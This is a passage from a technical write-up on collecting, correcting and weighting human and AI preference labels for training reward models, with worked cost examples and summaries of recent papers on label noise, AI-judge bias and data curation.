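| Sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 |
| Answering questions about news | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 |

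The differences are small, and on the last two tasks they are within the variation between training runs. But single labels beat the majority vote for every model on every task, as the rough measure would predict.

The targeted relabelling is more useful to someone extending a preference dataset. In the sentiment task, 57% of the labels that Chen and colleagues sent back for relabelling were wrong. When they relabelled randomly chosen examples instead, scores fell on all four tasks. Relabelling also suits the hard pairs identified by a map of the training data, because it can separate errors from exceptions. If two more annotators confirm the original label, the pair is probably an exception that the reward model needs to learn, and the developer should keep it.

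Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, found that the noisier the labels were, the more it helped to sample another label for an existing example instead of adding a new one. They compared poker hands using labels that depended on cards yet to be dealt, and trained image classifiers on handwritten digits with some of the labels deliberately corrupted. The rough measure doesn't predict this benefit. When pairs are free, it ranks a three-vote majority below single labels at every noise level, although the gap narrows as the noise grows. One likely reason is that the measure doesn't account for real models' ability to memorize wrong labels. Bertram and colleagues suggest starting with few repetitions and increasing them during training.

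A small number of heavily labelled examples may be enough. *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation* (Zhang, Gong and Choi, 2021) compared two ways of using 150,000 labels to train a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another: one label on each of 150,000 examples, or one label on each of 145,000 examples and ten on each of 500 others, with the votes kept as fractions. Training on the single labels first and then on the 500 examples raised the model's agreement with the majority of 100 annotators to 64.6%, from 57.8% with single labels alone, and brought its predictions much closer to how the annotators had divided. Mixing all the examples together gave only 58.4% accuracy, probably because the single labels outweighed the rest.

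Some of this gain may be due to coverage, because the 500 examples came from the same re-annotated collection as the test questions, while the single labels came from the original training data. The same objection applies to a smaller comparison, in which 500 examples with two labels each gave 61.4% accuracy and 1,000 single labels gave 60.2%.

#### Evidence on reward models

A search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that compared reward models trained on the same number of human labels, one with a single label per pair and the other with repeated labels on fewer pairs. Suitable data exists in the preference dataset used by *ResponseRank* (2025), where two people with a graduate degree in the subject and two crowdworkers labelled every pair. *ResponseRank* trains on one of the four labels, chosen at random, to imitate how developers usually collect preferences. A direct test could compare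 a reward model trained this way with one trained on all four labels for a quarter of the pairs.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* comes closest to comparing quality with quantity. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of its curated mixture, beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. But curation changed both the choice of pairs and the labels, so the result doesn't show how much the more reliable labels contributed.

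### When a third of the labels are flipped

Large datasets can make up for a lot of random label noise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators. They treated its scores as the true preferences and used them to label up to 300,000 pairs, with 300 pairs for each of 1,000 prompts. In the noisy version, they drew each label at random with its Bradley–Terry probability, which flipped 33.6% of the labels. They trained smaller reward models on the labels, used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts, and checked the picks against the 70-billion-parameter model's scores.

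With clean labels, the best gain in true score grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs, and this curve explained 99% of the variation. With a third of the labels flipped, the same kind of curve explained about 95%.

Their theory puts the same ceiling on the gain whether or not the labels are noisy:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of the true scores, K is how far the policy may drift from the reference policy, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With noisy labels, the guaranteed gain still grows at the same rate but is multiplied by a constant that depends on the noise. Aouad and colleagues therefore expect the pattern to appear only with more comparisons, though they don't say how many more. The rough measure gives an estimate of about nine times as many when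 33.6% of the labels are wrong. That is probably too high, because Bradley–Terry noise mostly flips labels on close pairs, where mistakes matter less.

Because growth is this slow, improving the reward model by labeling more pairs is expensive. If the fitted curve holds, going from 300,000 pairs to about 790,000 would bring only as much improvement as going from 600 to 1,200.

The proof also relies on comparing every pair within a fixed set of responses once. With 300,000 comparisons, each of 774 responses is compared with the 773 others, so mistakes average out across those comparisons without any pair being labelled twice. In the experiment, as in most real datasets, the pairs didn't share responses, so mistakes could average out only through features that many responses have in common. That may not help with a rare feature such as a fabricated citation.

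### Errors that annotators share

The theory also assumes that, given the true scores, the errors in different labels are independent. Suppose that in 15% of the pairs the worse answer sounds more confident, and annotators judge those pairs correctly only 30% of the time. On the other pairs they are right 83% of the time, so their overall accuracy is still 75%. A majority vote of three labels per pair raises overall accuracy to 82% but lowers accuracy on the misleading pairs from 30% to 22%. With fifteen votes, it falls to 5%. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy or agreement would think the labels had improved.

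Buying more pairs of the same kind doesn't help either. As the labels accumulate, the reward model's margin for the better answer in those pairs converges to ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85.

Using more annotators helps if their biases differ, but it doesn't correct a bias that nearly everyone shares. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026), spreading a small number of comparisons over many judges made the ranking worse because each judge contributed too little. With plenty of comparisons, more judges improved the ranking by diluting individual biases.

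### Paying for better annotators

The third option is to hire more accurate labelers. By the rough measure, a label that is right 95% of the time is worth 0.81, compared with 0.25 for one that is right 75% of the time, so the more accurate label is worth paying up to 3.2 times as much for. If experts charge five times as much, the budget buys 2,400 expert labels with a signal of 1,944, well below the 3,000 from spending it on the less accurate labels. But the measure counts only random mistakes. If experts check sources while other labelers judge by tone, the experts may be worth paying for on pairs where tone is misleading.

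#### Test questions with known answers

Better labels don't always require more expensive annotators. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) study how to check annotators' work by mixing in "golden questions", which are pairs whose answers the developer already knows. They recommend golden questions that have a clear answer and look like the rest of the work. To find candidates, they take the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident, and human experts can then screen them. On most of the six preference datasets they examined, the reward model agreed with the human label on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs where it was most confident.

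They tried this with 90 annotators and compared the golden questions with a common survey check, an instruction such as "Please select the first option". An obvious check like this mainly shows whether somebody is reading the instructions. For each type of check, they split the annotators into those who answered every check correctly and those who missed at least one. The two groups differed more in accuracy on ordinary pairs when split by the golden questions.

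A handful of golden questions isn't enough to catch annotators who pay attention only some of the time. Suppose attentive annotators answer 97% of the questions correctly, and careless ones, who guess half the time, answer 74% correctly. If the developer asks ten questions and requires nine correct answers, a careless annotator has about a 21% chance of passing. With fifty questions and a pass mark of 45, that chance falls below 1%, and almost every attentive annotator still passes. Liu and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred questions. They also show that bonuses complicate the test, because annotators who know the standard may work just hard enough to meet it.

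If developers choose golden questions by a reward model's confidence and the model favours length, an annotator could fail the test for correctly rejecting a long answer with a fabricated citation. They should include some pairs constructed to have a known answer, such as the two goldfish poems, only one of which follows the rule. Golden questions with a confident but wrong answer would also show whether annotators share the model's weakness.

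#### Estimating each user's attentiveness

Developers can't slip golden questions into ordinary chats, where users sometimes compare two answers to their own prompts. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two answers from models of different strength. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's answer with probability μ, the model for a single user is:

P(user picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

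η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone who always chooses carefully. With μ at 0.98, a user with η = 1 picks the stronger model 98% of the time, and a user with η = 0.2 picks it about 60% of the time. The method estimates the spread of η among all users, then each user's η.

In simulations with 400 users and 50 comparisons each, keeping only the most attentive 80% of users improved policies trained with DPO. Across two sets of prompts and two mixtures of users, the policies' win rates against the starting model rose by 1 to 6 percentage points, despite having less training data. When both answers came from the same model, μ was 0.5, so every user looked alike and filtering brought no gain. Real users are harder to judge because someone who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look inattentive, so the filter could remove a minority's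 preferences along with careless clicks.

#### Scoring annotators against each other

Repeated labels also let a developer compare annotators. The simplest method scores each annotator by how often they agree with the majority, but this works poorly with three votes because each annotator's own vote is a third of the total. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested this method with simulated annotators who labelled products. Weighting votes by agreement with the consensus was no better than a plain majority when each item had three votes. The Dawid–Skene method, which alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the kinds of mistakes each annotator makes until the estimates stop changing, was six to seven percentage points more accurate than the majority at recovering the true labels. It requires annotators to label some of the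 same items, so a developer who buys single labels should still have several people label a random sample of the pairs.

### Where repetition is worth buying

The case for buying more labels per pair is clearest for test sets, because a developer uses the same labels to judge every later reward model. If test labels are right 75% of the time and their errors are random, even a perfect reward model scores 75%, and two models with true accuracies of 80% and 90% score 65% and 70%. Using the majority of three votes per pair raises the two models' scores to 71% and 77%.

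How many votes to buy per pair depends on what the test measures. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulated data to find the cheapest way to tell two models apart. More items with fewer ratings each worked best when the metric counted how often one model came closer than the other to the human ratings. A metric based on the average distance from those ratings worked best with more ratings per item, and with 1,000 items it needed at least 25 raters per item. A developer checking whether a predicted 70% preference for a response matches the share of annotators who prefer it therefore needs many votes per pair.

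Even those numbers may be too low. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for habits that each rater carries over from item to item. On one dataset, this raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100. Giving separate batches to separate groups of raters also added variance, which is a reason to let the groups overlap.

Rare pairs with serious consequences are also worth labeling more than once. Suppose a dataset has only 200 pairs in which one response gives dangerous medical advice, and the developer can't easily get more. At 75% accuracy, about 50 of the labels would be wrong. Buying four more labels for each pair costs $1,040, and taking the majority vote cuts the expected number of wrong labels to about 21, provided the annotators make their mistakes independently. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the $1,040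 would be better spent on a doctor to check the pairs.

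## Adding AI labels without losing the human signal

An AI label is a preference label given by a language model or another reward model instead of a person. AI labels cost 1.5 cents each, so the $1,040 needed for four more human votes on each of 200 medical pairs would buy about 69,000 of them, enough to cover subjects and kinds of response that human annotators would never get to. But if a single AI judge supplies all of those labels, it will tend to make the same mistake on every similar pair.

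*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia et al., 2026) lists three biases that earlier research found in AI judges. The judges favour longer answers, answers from models similar to themselves, and whichever answer comes first. Showing the answers in random order stops the last bias from favouring either response. The other two don't average out over more labels. If a judge prefers a long answer to a better short one, it will probably do so again if asked again, and its labels on ten thousand similar pairs will teach the reward model that length is good.

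AI judges may also reflect some people's preferences less accurately than others'. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, compared language models' internal representations of preferred and rejected responses. On PRISM, a dataset from annotators with varied cultural backgrounds, the average representations of the two kinds of response differed clearly in a model that had only been pretrained. The difference was much smaller or absent in the version trained to follow instructions and preferences. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that models with this further training make poor judges for people whose preferences differ from those in the training data. The evidence is indirect because it comes from representations rather than labels, but it is a reason to compare an AI judge's labels with those of the people it stands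 in for.

### What 40,000 AI labels add to 400 human ones

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the more detailed of two answers, and the true rate is 50%. With 400 human labels, the standard error of the estimate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 2.5 percentage points. An AI judge then labels 40,000 more pairs from the same pool and picks the detailed answer 55% of the time. This estimate has a standard error of only 0.25 points, but it is 5 points too high.

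Pooling all 40,400 labels gives an estimate of about 54.95%, which keeps 99% of the AI labels' bias. Buying more AI labels would make the developer more confident in the estimate without making it more accurate.

A better method is to have the judge label the 400 human-labelled pairs too, and subtract its average error on them:

corrected rate = AI rate on the 40,000 − (AI rate on the 400 − human rate on the 400)

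If the 400 pairs are a random sample from the pool, the bracket estimates the judge's bias, and subtracting it removes the bias on average. How precise the result is depends on how often the judge agrees with people on individual pairs. With d for the share of pairs on which they disagree and b for the bias:

standard error ≈ √((d − b²)/400 + 0.25/40,000)

At 90% agreement, this comes to 1.6 points, clearly better than the 2.5 points from human labels alone. At 68% agreement, it is 2.8 points, so the developer would do better to ignore the AI labels. In this example, the correction helps only if agreement is above about 75%.

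A tuned correction avoids that loss by using only as much of the AI information as it is worth:

tuned rate = human rate on the 400 + λ × (AI rate on the 40,000 − AI rate on the 400)

Setting λ to 1 applies the full correction, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's labels. The judge's bias is the same on both sets of pairs, so it cancels for any λ. The best λ is close to the slope from a regression of the human labels on the AI labels, which is about 0.80 when the two agree on 90% of pairs and 0.36 when they agree on 68%.

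| Standard error, in percentage points | 90% agreement | 68% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Full correction | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Tuned correction | 1.5 | 2.3 |

In practice the developer has to estimate λ from the same 400 pairs, which costs a little precision.

The human labels cost $520 at $1.30 each, and the 40,000 AI labels cost about $600. For another $600, the developer could have bought 461 more human labels and got a standard error of 1.7 points without any AI judge. The AI labels are therefore a slightly better purchase at 90% agreement and a clearly worse one at 68%. Most of them are unnecessary, though, because with only 4,000 AI labels, costing $60, the tuned correction already gets to 1.6 points at 90% agreement and 2.3 at 68%. Adding more helps little because the 400 human-labeled pairs limit how precisely the developer can measure the judge's errors.

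AI labels can help more with training a reward model than with estimating a single rate, because a reward model has to learn about many kinds of pair, most of them absent from any small human sample. They also carry more risk there, because a correction calculated over the whole pool fixes only the overall average. If 2% of the pairs contain a fabricated citation, the 400 human-labelled pairs include about eight of them, and the judge could be wrong on most of those without much effect on its average error.

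### Correcting the training loss

Xia and colleagues apply the same correction to the loss used in DPO:

corrected loss = average loss on the AI-labelled pairs − weighted average, over the human-labelled pairs, of (loss with the AI label − loss with the human label)

The first part teaches the policy the AI judge's preferences, and the second subtracts the judge's errors on the pairs that people also labelled. Xia and colleagues relate this to prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for combining a few real measurements with many predictions. Their method trains policies, but a reward model's loss has the same form, so the correction should carry over.

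The weights are needed because different models may have written the responses in the two datasets. Each weight is the probability that the model that wrote the AI-labelled responses would write a pair's two responses, divided by the same probability for the model that wrote the human-labelled responses. These ratios can become so extreme that a few pairs could dominate the correction. For example, if the first model gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a probability just 1% higher than the second does, the weight for two responses of 200 tokens each is 1.01⁴⁰⁰, or about 54.

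The method also requires the human-labelled pairs to include every kind of response that appears in the AI-labelled data, because weighting can't make up for a kind that people never labelled. The weights don't adjust for differences in prompts either. If people labelled cooking questions and the judge labelled legal ones, the legal labels would be corrected using the judge's errors on cooking.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, use a simpler version for models that generate images. They usually draw the pairs for human labelling uniformly from one large pool, so they can leave out the weights. They prove that the corrected loss then equals the human-label loss on average, however bad the AI labels are. They also show that it amounts to ordinary training with altered targets. A pair that only the AI judge labelled keeps its AI label, while a pair that a person labelled as well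 gets this target:

target = AI label + (total pairs / human-labelled pairs) × (human label − AI label)

With 400 human-labelled pairs and 40,000 others, the ratio of all pairs to human-labelled pairs is 101. If the judge chose response A (a label of 1) and the person chose B (a label of 0), the target is 1 − 101 = −100. At 68% agreement, the judge and the person would disagree on 128 of the 400 pairs, and each of those would have a target of either −100 or 101.

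Such targets are right on average but hard to train on. An ordinary label pushes on the margin with a strength of at most 1, and the push fades as the model learns. When the person and the judge disagree on a pair, the bracket in the corrected loss is linear in the margin, so the push towards the human answer never fades. A model that can memorize individual pairs could lower its loss indefinitely by making these margins ever more extreme. This constant push amplifies annotators' mistakes as much as their valid corrections, which is a good reason to spend more on label precision for pairs that will correct an AI judge than for ordinary training pairs. A developer can also multiply the AI terms by a λ below 1, as in the tuned rate, and choose λ using held-out human labels.

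Xia and colleagues derive a limit on how far the policy their method produces can fall short of the best one. One term in that limit is proportional to √(d/n), where d is again the rate of disagreement and n is the number of human labels. To keep that term the same size, a judge that disagrees with people on 10% of pairs needs about a third as many human labels as one that disagrees on 32%.

Their experiments are less informative. They imitated AI labels by reversing 40% of the labels at random, then supplied the correct labels for a fifth of the pairs. In a test where a small language model learned to write positive film reviews, the corrected policy beat the starting model 93% of the time, compared with 84% for ordinary DPO on the mixed labels and 96% for DPO on all the correct labels. But random reversals don't favour length or any other feature, so they mostly average out, unlike the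 biases the method is meant to remove. The comparison also left out a policy trained only on the fifth of the pairs given correct labels. The simple example suggests that, at 60% agreement, such a policy might have done better than the corrected one.

### How Skywork-Reward-V2 divides the work

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes the largest of these projects. Its developers collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. People set the standard, and AI judges applied it.

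The first stage produced about a million pairs over eight rounds. A language model described each pair, including the type of task, how objective and how controversial the preference was, what a good answer should have, and how to judge that pair. Human annotators then checked a set of "gold" pairs and their descriptions. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. They could consult language models but had to make the final decision themselves.

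AI judges labelled a larger set of "silver" pairs. The developers trained the reward model on the silver pairs and tested it on the gold ones, then looked for more pairs like those it had got wrong. For each gold pair, let p be the probability that the reward model gave to the human label. The number of similar pairs to retrieve was:

- 8 if p was 0.5 or less
- 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p was above 0.5

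A gold pair with p = 0.6 therefore brought in four more pairs, and one with p = 0.95 brought in only one. The developers measured similarity by comparing the prompts together with their descriptions. Because this rule starts from human labels rather than the reward model's own uncertainty, it can find confident mistakes, which selection by small margins misses, but only near pairs that people have already checked.

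AI judges labelled the retrieved pairs. Their instructions included similar gold pairs and their human labels as examples. The developers asked each of several language models repeatedly and combined the answers.

No people took part in the second stage. The developers kept any pair whose existing label matched the current reward model's preference and sent the rest to the AI judges. As another check, they trained a separate reward model only on human-verified pairs. A pair passed if its original label agreed with this model and with either the AI judges or the main reward model. About 5 million pairs passed without any new labels.

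Checking only the disagreements saves a lot of money but misses mistakes that the label and the reward model share. In the fabricated citation example, the preferences of a model that measures only length would match the wrong label whenever the longer answer had won despite its fabricated citation, so those pairs would go unchecked. The correctly labelled pairs would go to the judges instead, who may also favour length. The model trained on human-verified pairs gives some protection, but only against errors that the annotators noticed.

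The experiments on the first round support the use of people, with a qualification. Filtering extra pairs with AI judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which may be noise. Filtering with people raised it by 2.3. Adding similar gold pairs to the AI judges' instructions was worth 0.9 points over plain AI labelling. A separate test varied what the annotators had to work with:

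| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The AI-written descriptions as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full procedure, with search and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The three groups of annotations covered different pairs, and reward models trained on those pairs beforehand differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain from unaided human judgement could also be noise. People made a large difference only when they had guidelines and could check the answers, which is evidence for the value of precise labels rather than of human labels as such. The test doesn't show whether the full procedure is the best use of a fixed budget, because it didn't hold labelling cost constant.

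When the developers reversed the labels of discarded pairs and added these pairs to the training data of their best 8-billion-parameter model, its average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6, so many of the original labels were evidently wrong.

### Learning how much weight each pair deserves

Instead of keeping or discarding a pair, a developer can give it more or less weight in training. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, learn these weights from a small set of trusted human labels, which they call the target set. They train a reward model on this loss:

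weighted loss = sum over all pairs of (weight × loss on the pair)

They then calculate how the model's loss on the target set would change if each training pair had counted slightly more. This requires differentiating through the training steps, and the result is called a metagradient. Pairs that increase the target loss lose weight, down to a minimum of zero, and pairs that reduce it gain weight. Training continues with the new weights, and the process repeats.

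The human data consists of 155,577 preferences from visitors to Arena, a site for comparing chatbots. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model from Google, labelled the same pairs and agreed with the visitors on 68% of them. It was not necessarily wrong on the other 32%, because individual visitors make mistakes and have their own tastes.

Driss and colleagues trained reward models with 0.5 billion parameters on 45,000 human-labelled pairs, on 110,000 different pairs with AI labels, and on both sets together. They tested the models on expert-level prompts from Arena. With equal weights, training on the human-labelled pairs alone gave the best result. With learned weights, training on the AI-labelled pairs alone came much closer to matching the human-labelled pairs, and training on both sets gave the best result.

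This is the most direct evidence that AI labels can add to a human dataset after simple pooling has failed. The size of the benefit is uncertain because Driss and colleagues show the mixture's results only as a graph and tested on just 547 pairs. They also note signs that the weights were overfitting the 3,000 target pairs.

The method clearly helped when the target was unlike the training data. For prompts in science, mathematics and coding, training on all 155,577 human pairs gave a test loss of 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 a model gets by assigning 50% to each response in every pair. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557. The geometric mean of the probability the model gave to the recorded label rose from about 52% to 57%.

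Trusted pairs can serve as training data or as the target set. Driss and colleagues found it best to reserve 250 science and coding pairs as the target and train on the rest. This beat training on all of them at every budget they tried, from a quarter of the 6,796 available pairs to the full set.

The comparison with simpler methods also shows that a filter meant to remove bad labels can create a strong new length shortcut. Some methods estimate how useful each pair is and keep only the best. One of them, TracIn, kept a tenth of the Arena pairs, and the shorter response had won in 81% of those, compared with 40% of the whole pool. The resulting model's test loss was 1.74, far worse than giving both responses even odds.

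Learning the weights takes a lot of computing. Even with such a small reward model, the method needed about 58 GPU-hours on 77,000 human pairs to reach a result that no method using less computing matched. That much computing is easier to justify if the weights can be reused, and weights learned on the small model did improve reward models of up to 7 billion parameters. A version that calculates each weight from the pair's text also worked on new pairs, so a developer wouldn't have to relearn the weights for every batch.

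### Spreading 500 human labels over 50,000 pairs

Galatolo and Beloucif use human labels to train the AI labeller. They train a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to tell preferred responses from rejected ones using a language model's internal representations of the responses in 500 labelled pairs. The probe then labels up to 50,000 other pairs, and they train a policy on those pairs. Fitting the probe takes less than a minute on one GPU.

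On the Anthropic HH data, the probe agreed with the recorded labels on 57% to 62% of pairs, not far below the roughly 63% rate at which annotators agree with each other. Language models that judged the pairs directly got between 47% and 51%, no better than guessing, even though the largest had 14 billion parameters. On Nectar, an easier dataset, the 14-billion-parameter model got 90% and the probe about 75%. A probe therefore makes most sense where a test on human labels shows that the available AI judges do badly.

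Galatolo and Beloucif compared DPO on the probe's labels with DPO on growing numbers of human labels. Using 500 human labels either way, the probe's labels gave the better policy for four of five models, although for one of the four the difference was negligible. This table shows how often the policy trained on the probe's labels won and lost against policies trained on more human labels, with the rest ties:

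| Model | Against 1,000 human labels | Against 2,500 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 14B | 47% won, 41% lost | 35% won, 56% lost |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 33% won, 39% lost | 30% won, 56% lost |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 40% won, 34% lost | 33% won, 51% lost |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 36% won, 30% lost | 30% won, 43% lost |
| Qwen 3, 0.6B | 29% won, 27% lost | 15% won, 47% lost |

For most of the models, human labels overtook the probe once there were between 1,000 and 2,500 of them. For Gemma, 1,000 were already enough. The rough measure of signal used earlier for majority votes gives a similar range. If we treat the recorded labels as correct, 50,000 labels that are right 57% to 62% of the time are worth about 1,000 to 2,900 correct ones. The match may be partly luck, because the measure assumes independent errors and a probe's errors are related to one another.

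At $1.30 a label, 500 human labels cost $650 and 2,500 cost $3,250, so label propagation saves at most $2,600 on this dataset. It is more attractive when suitable annotators are hard to find, as they are for some languages. But the results come from policies judged mostly by another language model, and the probe's mistakes might affect a reward model differently. The probe also can't learn a preference that its 500 pairs don't show. If none of them contains a fabricated citation, it will label any of the 50,000 pairs that do by whatever other features it has learned.

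### Synthetic pairs near known ones

Labelling more pairs still requires somebody or something to write the responses. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, skip the text and create new pairs of embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents responses. Their method, LENS, works in four steps:

1. Train a small network to compress each embedding into a few numbers (they use 16) and rebuild it.
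2. Add random noise to the compressed versions of a preferred and a rejected response.
3. Rebuild embeddings from the noisy versions.
4. Combine the new and original embeddings into pairs, with the same side preferred as before, and train a reward model on them.

Adding four noisy versions of each response turns one labelled pair into 25. Tao and colleagues started from 1,000 labelled pairs and report that this method produced better reward models than adding text written and labelled by language models. They also report that it generated the data 18 times faster.

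The method assumes that small changes to a response don't change which one is better. Tao and colleagues prove a version of this:

true margin of the new pair ≥ true margin of the original pair − effect of the noise − effect of the rebuilding error

The effect of the noise grows with its size and with the square root of the number of compressed dimensions. If the two effects add up to at most 0.5, the same response is still better when the original margin is 3, but may not be when the margin is 0.3. Ambiguous comparisons are therefore poor pairs to start from. A mistaken human label also produces 25 mistaken pairs.

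Synthetic pairs like these help a reward model generalize more smoothly near the data it has already seen, which can prevent overfitting when there are only a thousand labels, but they add little coverage. If the longer response contains the fabricated citation in every original pair, the same will be true in nearly every synthetic pair, and the reward model still can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the citation.

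A synthetic pair adds coverage when something other than a nearby human label determines which response is better. In the goldfish poems, for example, the rule about the letter g determines the winner regardless of what else is in the dataset. A developer can produce many such pairs for instructions that a program can check, or for code that can be tested. Tone and tact usually can't be checked this way, so new kinds of pairs need labels from a person or from a judge that the developer has tested against people.

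### Deciding which pairs need a person

With AI judges available, the developer has to choose which pairs deserve a human label. Suppose an AI judge has labelled 10,000 pairs. It is right on 90% of 9,000 ordinary pairs and on 30% of 1,000 pairs in which the worse answer cites sources that don't exist. That makes 1,600 wrong labels. The judge is unsure about 2,000 of the ordinary pairs and gets 30% of those wrong, but it is always confident about the pairs with false sources. If the developer can pay for 1,000 human labels and people are always right, three rules give these results:

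| Which pairs go to people | AI mistakes corrected | Cost per correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 160 | $8.13 |
| 1,000 that the judge is unsure about | 300 | $4.33 |
| 200 at random, then 800 from the group with the most disagreements | 592 | $2.20 |

Sending people the pairs the judge is unsure about beats random choice here, but it leaves all 700 mistakes about false sources in place. The final rule finds these mistakes because the random sample contains about 20 pairs with false sources, and people disagree with the judge on about 14 of them. The rule works only if the developer can recognize the group without knowing the right answer, for instance by picking out every pair in which a response cites sources. If that brings in many pairs with genuine sources, each correction takes more human labels.

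Another possible rule is to send a pair to a person when the AI judge and the reward model disagree. Their disagreement is informative if they learned from different data. But a reward model trained on the judge's labels will also be confident in the false sources, so the two won't disagree on the pairs that most need a person.

All of these rules except the random one give people a sample of pairs that doesn't represent the whole pool. If people see mostly pairs that the judge gets wrong, its average error on those pairs will be much larger than its error across the pool, and subtracting that average will overcorrect. The developer can fix this by selecting each pair with a known probability and weighting it by the inverse of that probability. For example, if people label half the pairs with cited sources and 5% of the rest, each labeled pair from the first group counts twice in the correction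 and each from the second counts 20 times. Every pair must have some chance of going to a person, including those on which the judge and the reward model confidently agree.

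## Training on noisy and ambiguous labels

Once the labels are in, some pairs will look doubtful. Annotators may have split on them, or a reward model trained on the dataset may predict the opposite of the recorded label. The developer has already paid for these pairs, and the training loss determines what the reward model learns from them. In this table, m is the predicted margin in favour of the response recorded as better:

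| Treatment | Loss on the pair |
|---|---|
| Keep | −ln σ(m) |
| Drop | 0 |
| Flip the label | −ln σ(−m) |
| Soften the label | −t ln σ(m) − (1 − t) ln σ(−m) |
| Give the pair less weight | −w ln σ(m) |

The soft label t can be the fraction of annotators who preferred the response. Label smoothing instead uses the same value, such as 0.9, for every pair. The weight w is between 0 and 1.

### One pair under three kinds of label

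Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A. The developer could record a hard label for A, a soft label of 0.6 or a tie. The simplest way to train on a tie is with a soft label of 0.5. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, treat "equal" as a separate answer, which annotators give when the margin they perceive is within a threshold ζ of zero:

P(equal) = σ(ζ − m) − σ(−ζ − m)

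With ζ at 0.69, a pair with a margin of zero gets each of the three answers a third of the time. The losses are:

| Predicted margin for A | Hard label for A | Soft label of 0.6 | Tie as a soft label of 0.5 | Tie as a separate answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| 0.405 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 2.71 |

The last column is higher throughout because the model has to divide its probability among three answers, so its values are comparable only with each other. Under the hard label, a larger margin always lowers the loss. The soft label's loss is lowest at a margin of 0.405, where A wins 60% of the time, and the loss for both kinds of tie is lowest at a margin of zero.

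A reward model can still learn the right margin from hard labels if the dataset contains many similar pairs with one vote each, because about 60% of the labels will then favour A. If each pair is instead labelled by the majority of fifteen votes, about 79% of the labels will favour A, and the model will learn a margin of 1.3, about three times the true one. A developer who has bought repeated labels should therefore keep the vote fractions when annotators disagree because the comparison is ambiguous.

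Softening a label and reducing its weight are easy to confuse because they can have the same effect at first. At a margin of zero, a hard label pushes the margin up with a strength of 0.5. A weight of 0.2 reduces this to 0.1, and so does a soft label of 0.6. At a margin of 1, the down-weighted label still pushes the margin up, with a strength of 0.05, but the soft label pushes it down with a strength of 0.13. Reducing the weight suits a label that the developer doesn't trust, while softening suits a pair on which people disagree.

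### How much random noise reward models can bear

Afsharrad and colleagues tested the effect of noise using HelpSteer2, where each pair has a rating from −3 to 3. They replaced some of the ratings with random draws from the seven possible values and trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on the result. They then tested it on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two collections of pairs with known preferences. A random rating often points the right way by luck. If the original rating expressed a preference, a random one reverses it three times in seven and turns it into a tie one time in seven, which gives the second column:

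| Ratings replaced | Preferences reversed | RewardBench average | RM-Bench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

With 25% random ratings, performance matched the clean baseline on RM-Bench, as Afsharrad and colleagues conclude, but the RewardBench average fell by almost four points. The effect also varied by subject. With half the ratings random, the RewardBench score for safety fell only from 0.897 to 0.878, while the score for reasoning fell from 0.804 to 0.619. The reasoning score was higher, at 0.724, with 75% random ratings, so individual figures are rough.

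Earlier work had suggested that reward models tolerate even more noise. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy. These percentages make the models look better than they were, because guessing is right half the time. A model whose best accuracy is 70% would fall to 66.5% if it kept 95% of that accuracy, and to about 55% if it kept 79%.

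Shen and colleagues also found that the predicted probabilities moved towards one half as they flipped more labels. The Bradley–Terry model explains why. If annotators truly prefer a response with probability p and a share e of the labels is flipped at random, the recorded preference rate is:

recorded rate = e + (1 − 2e) × p

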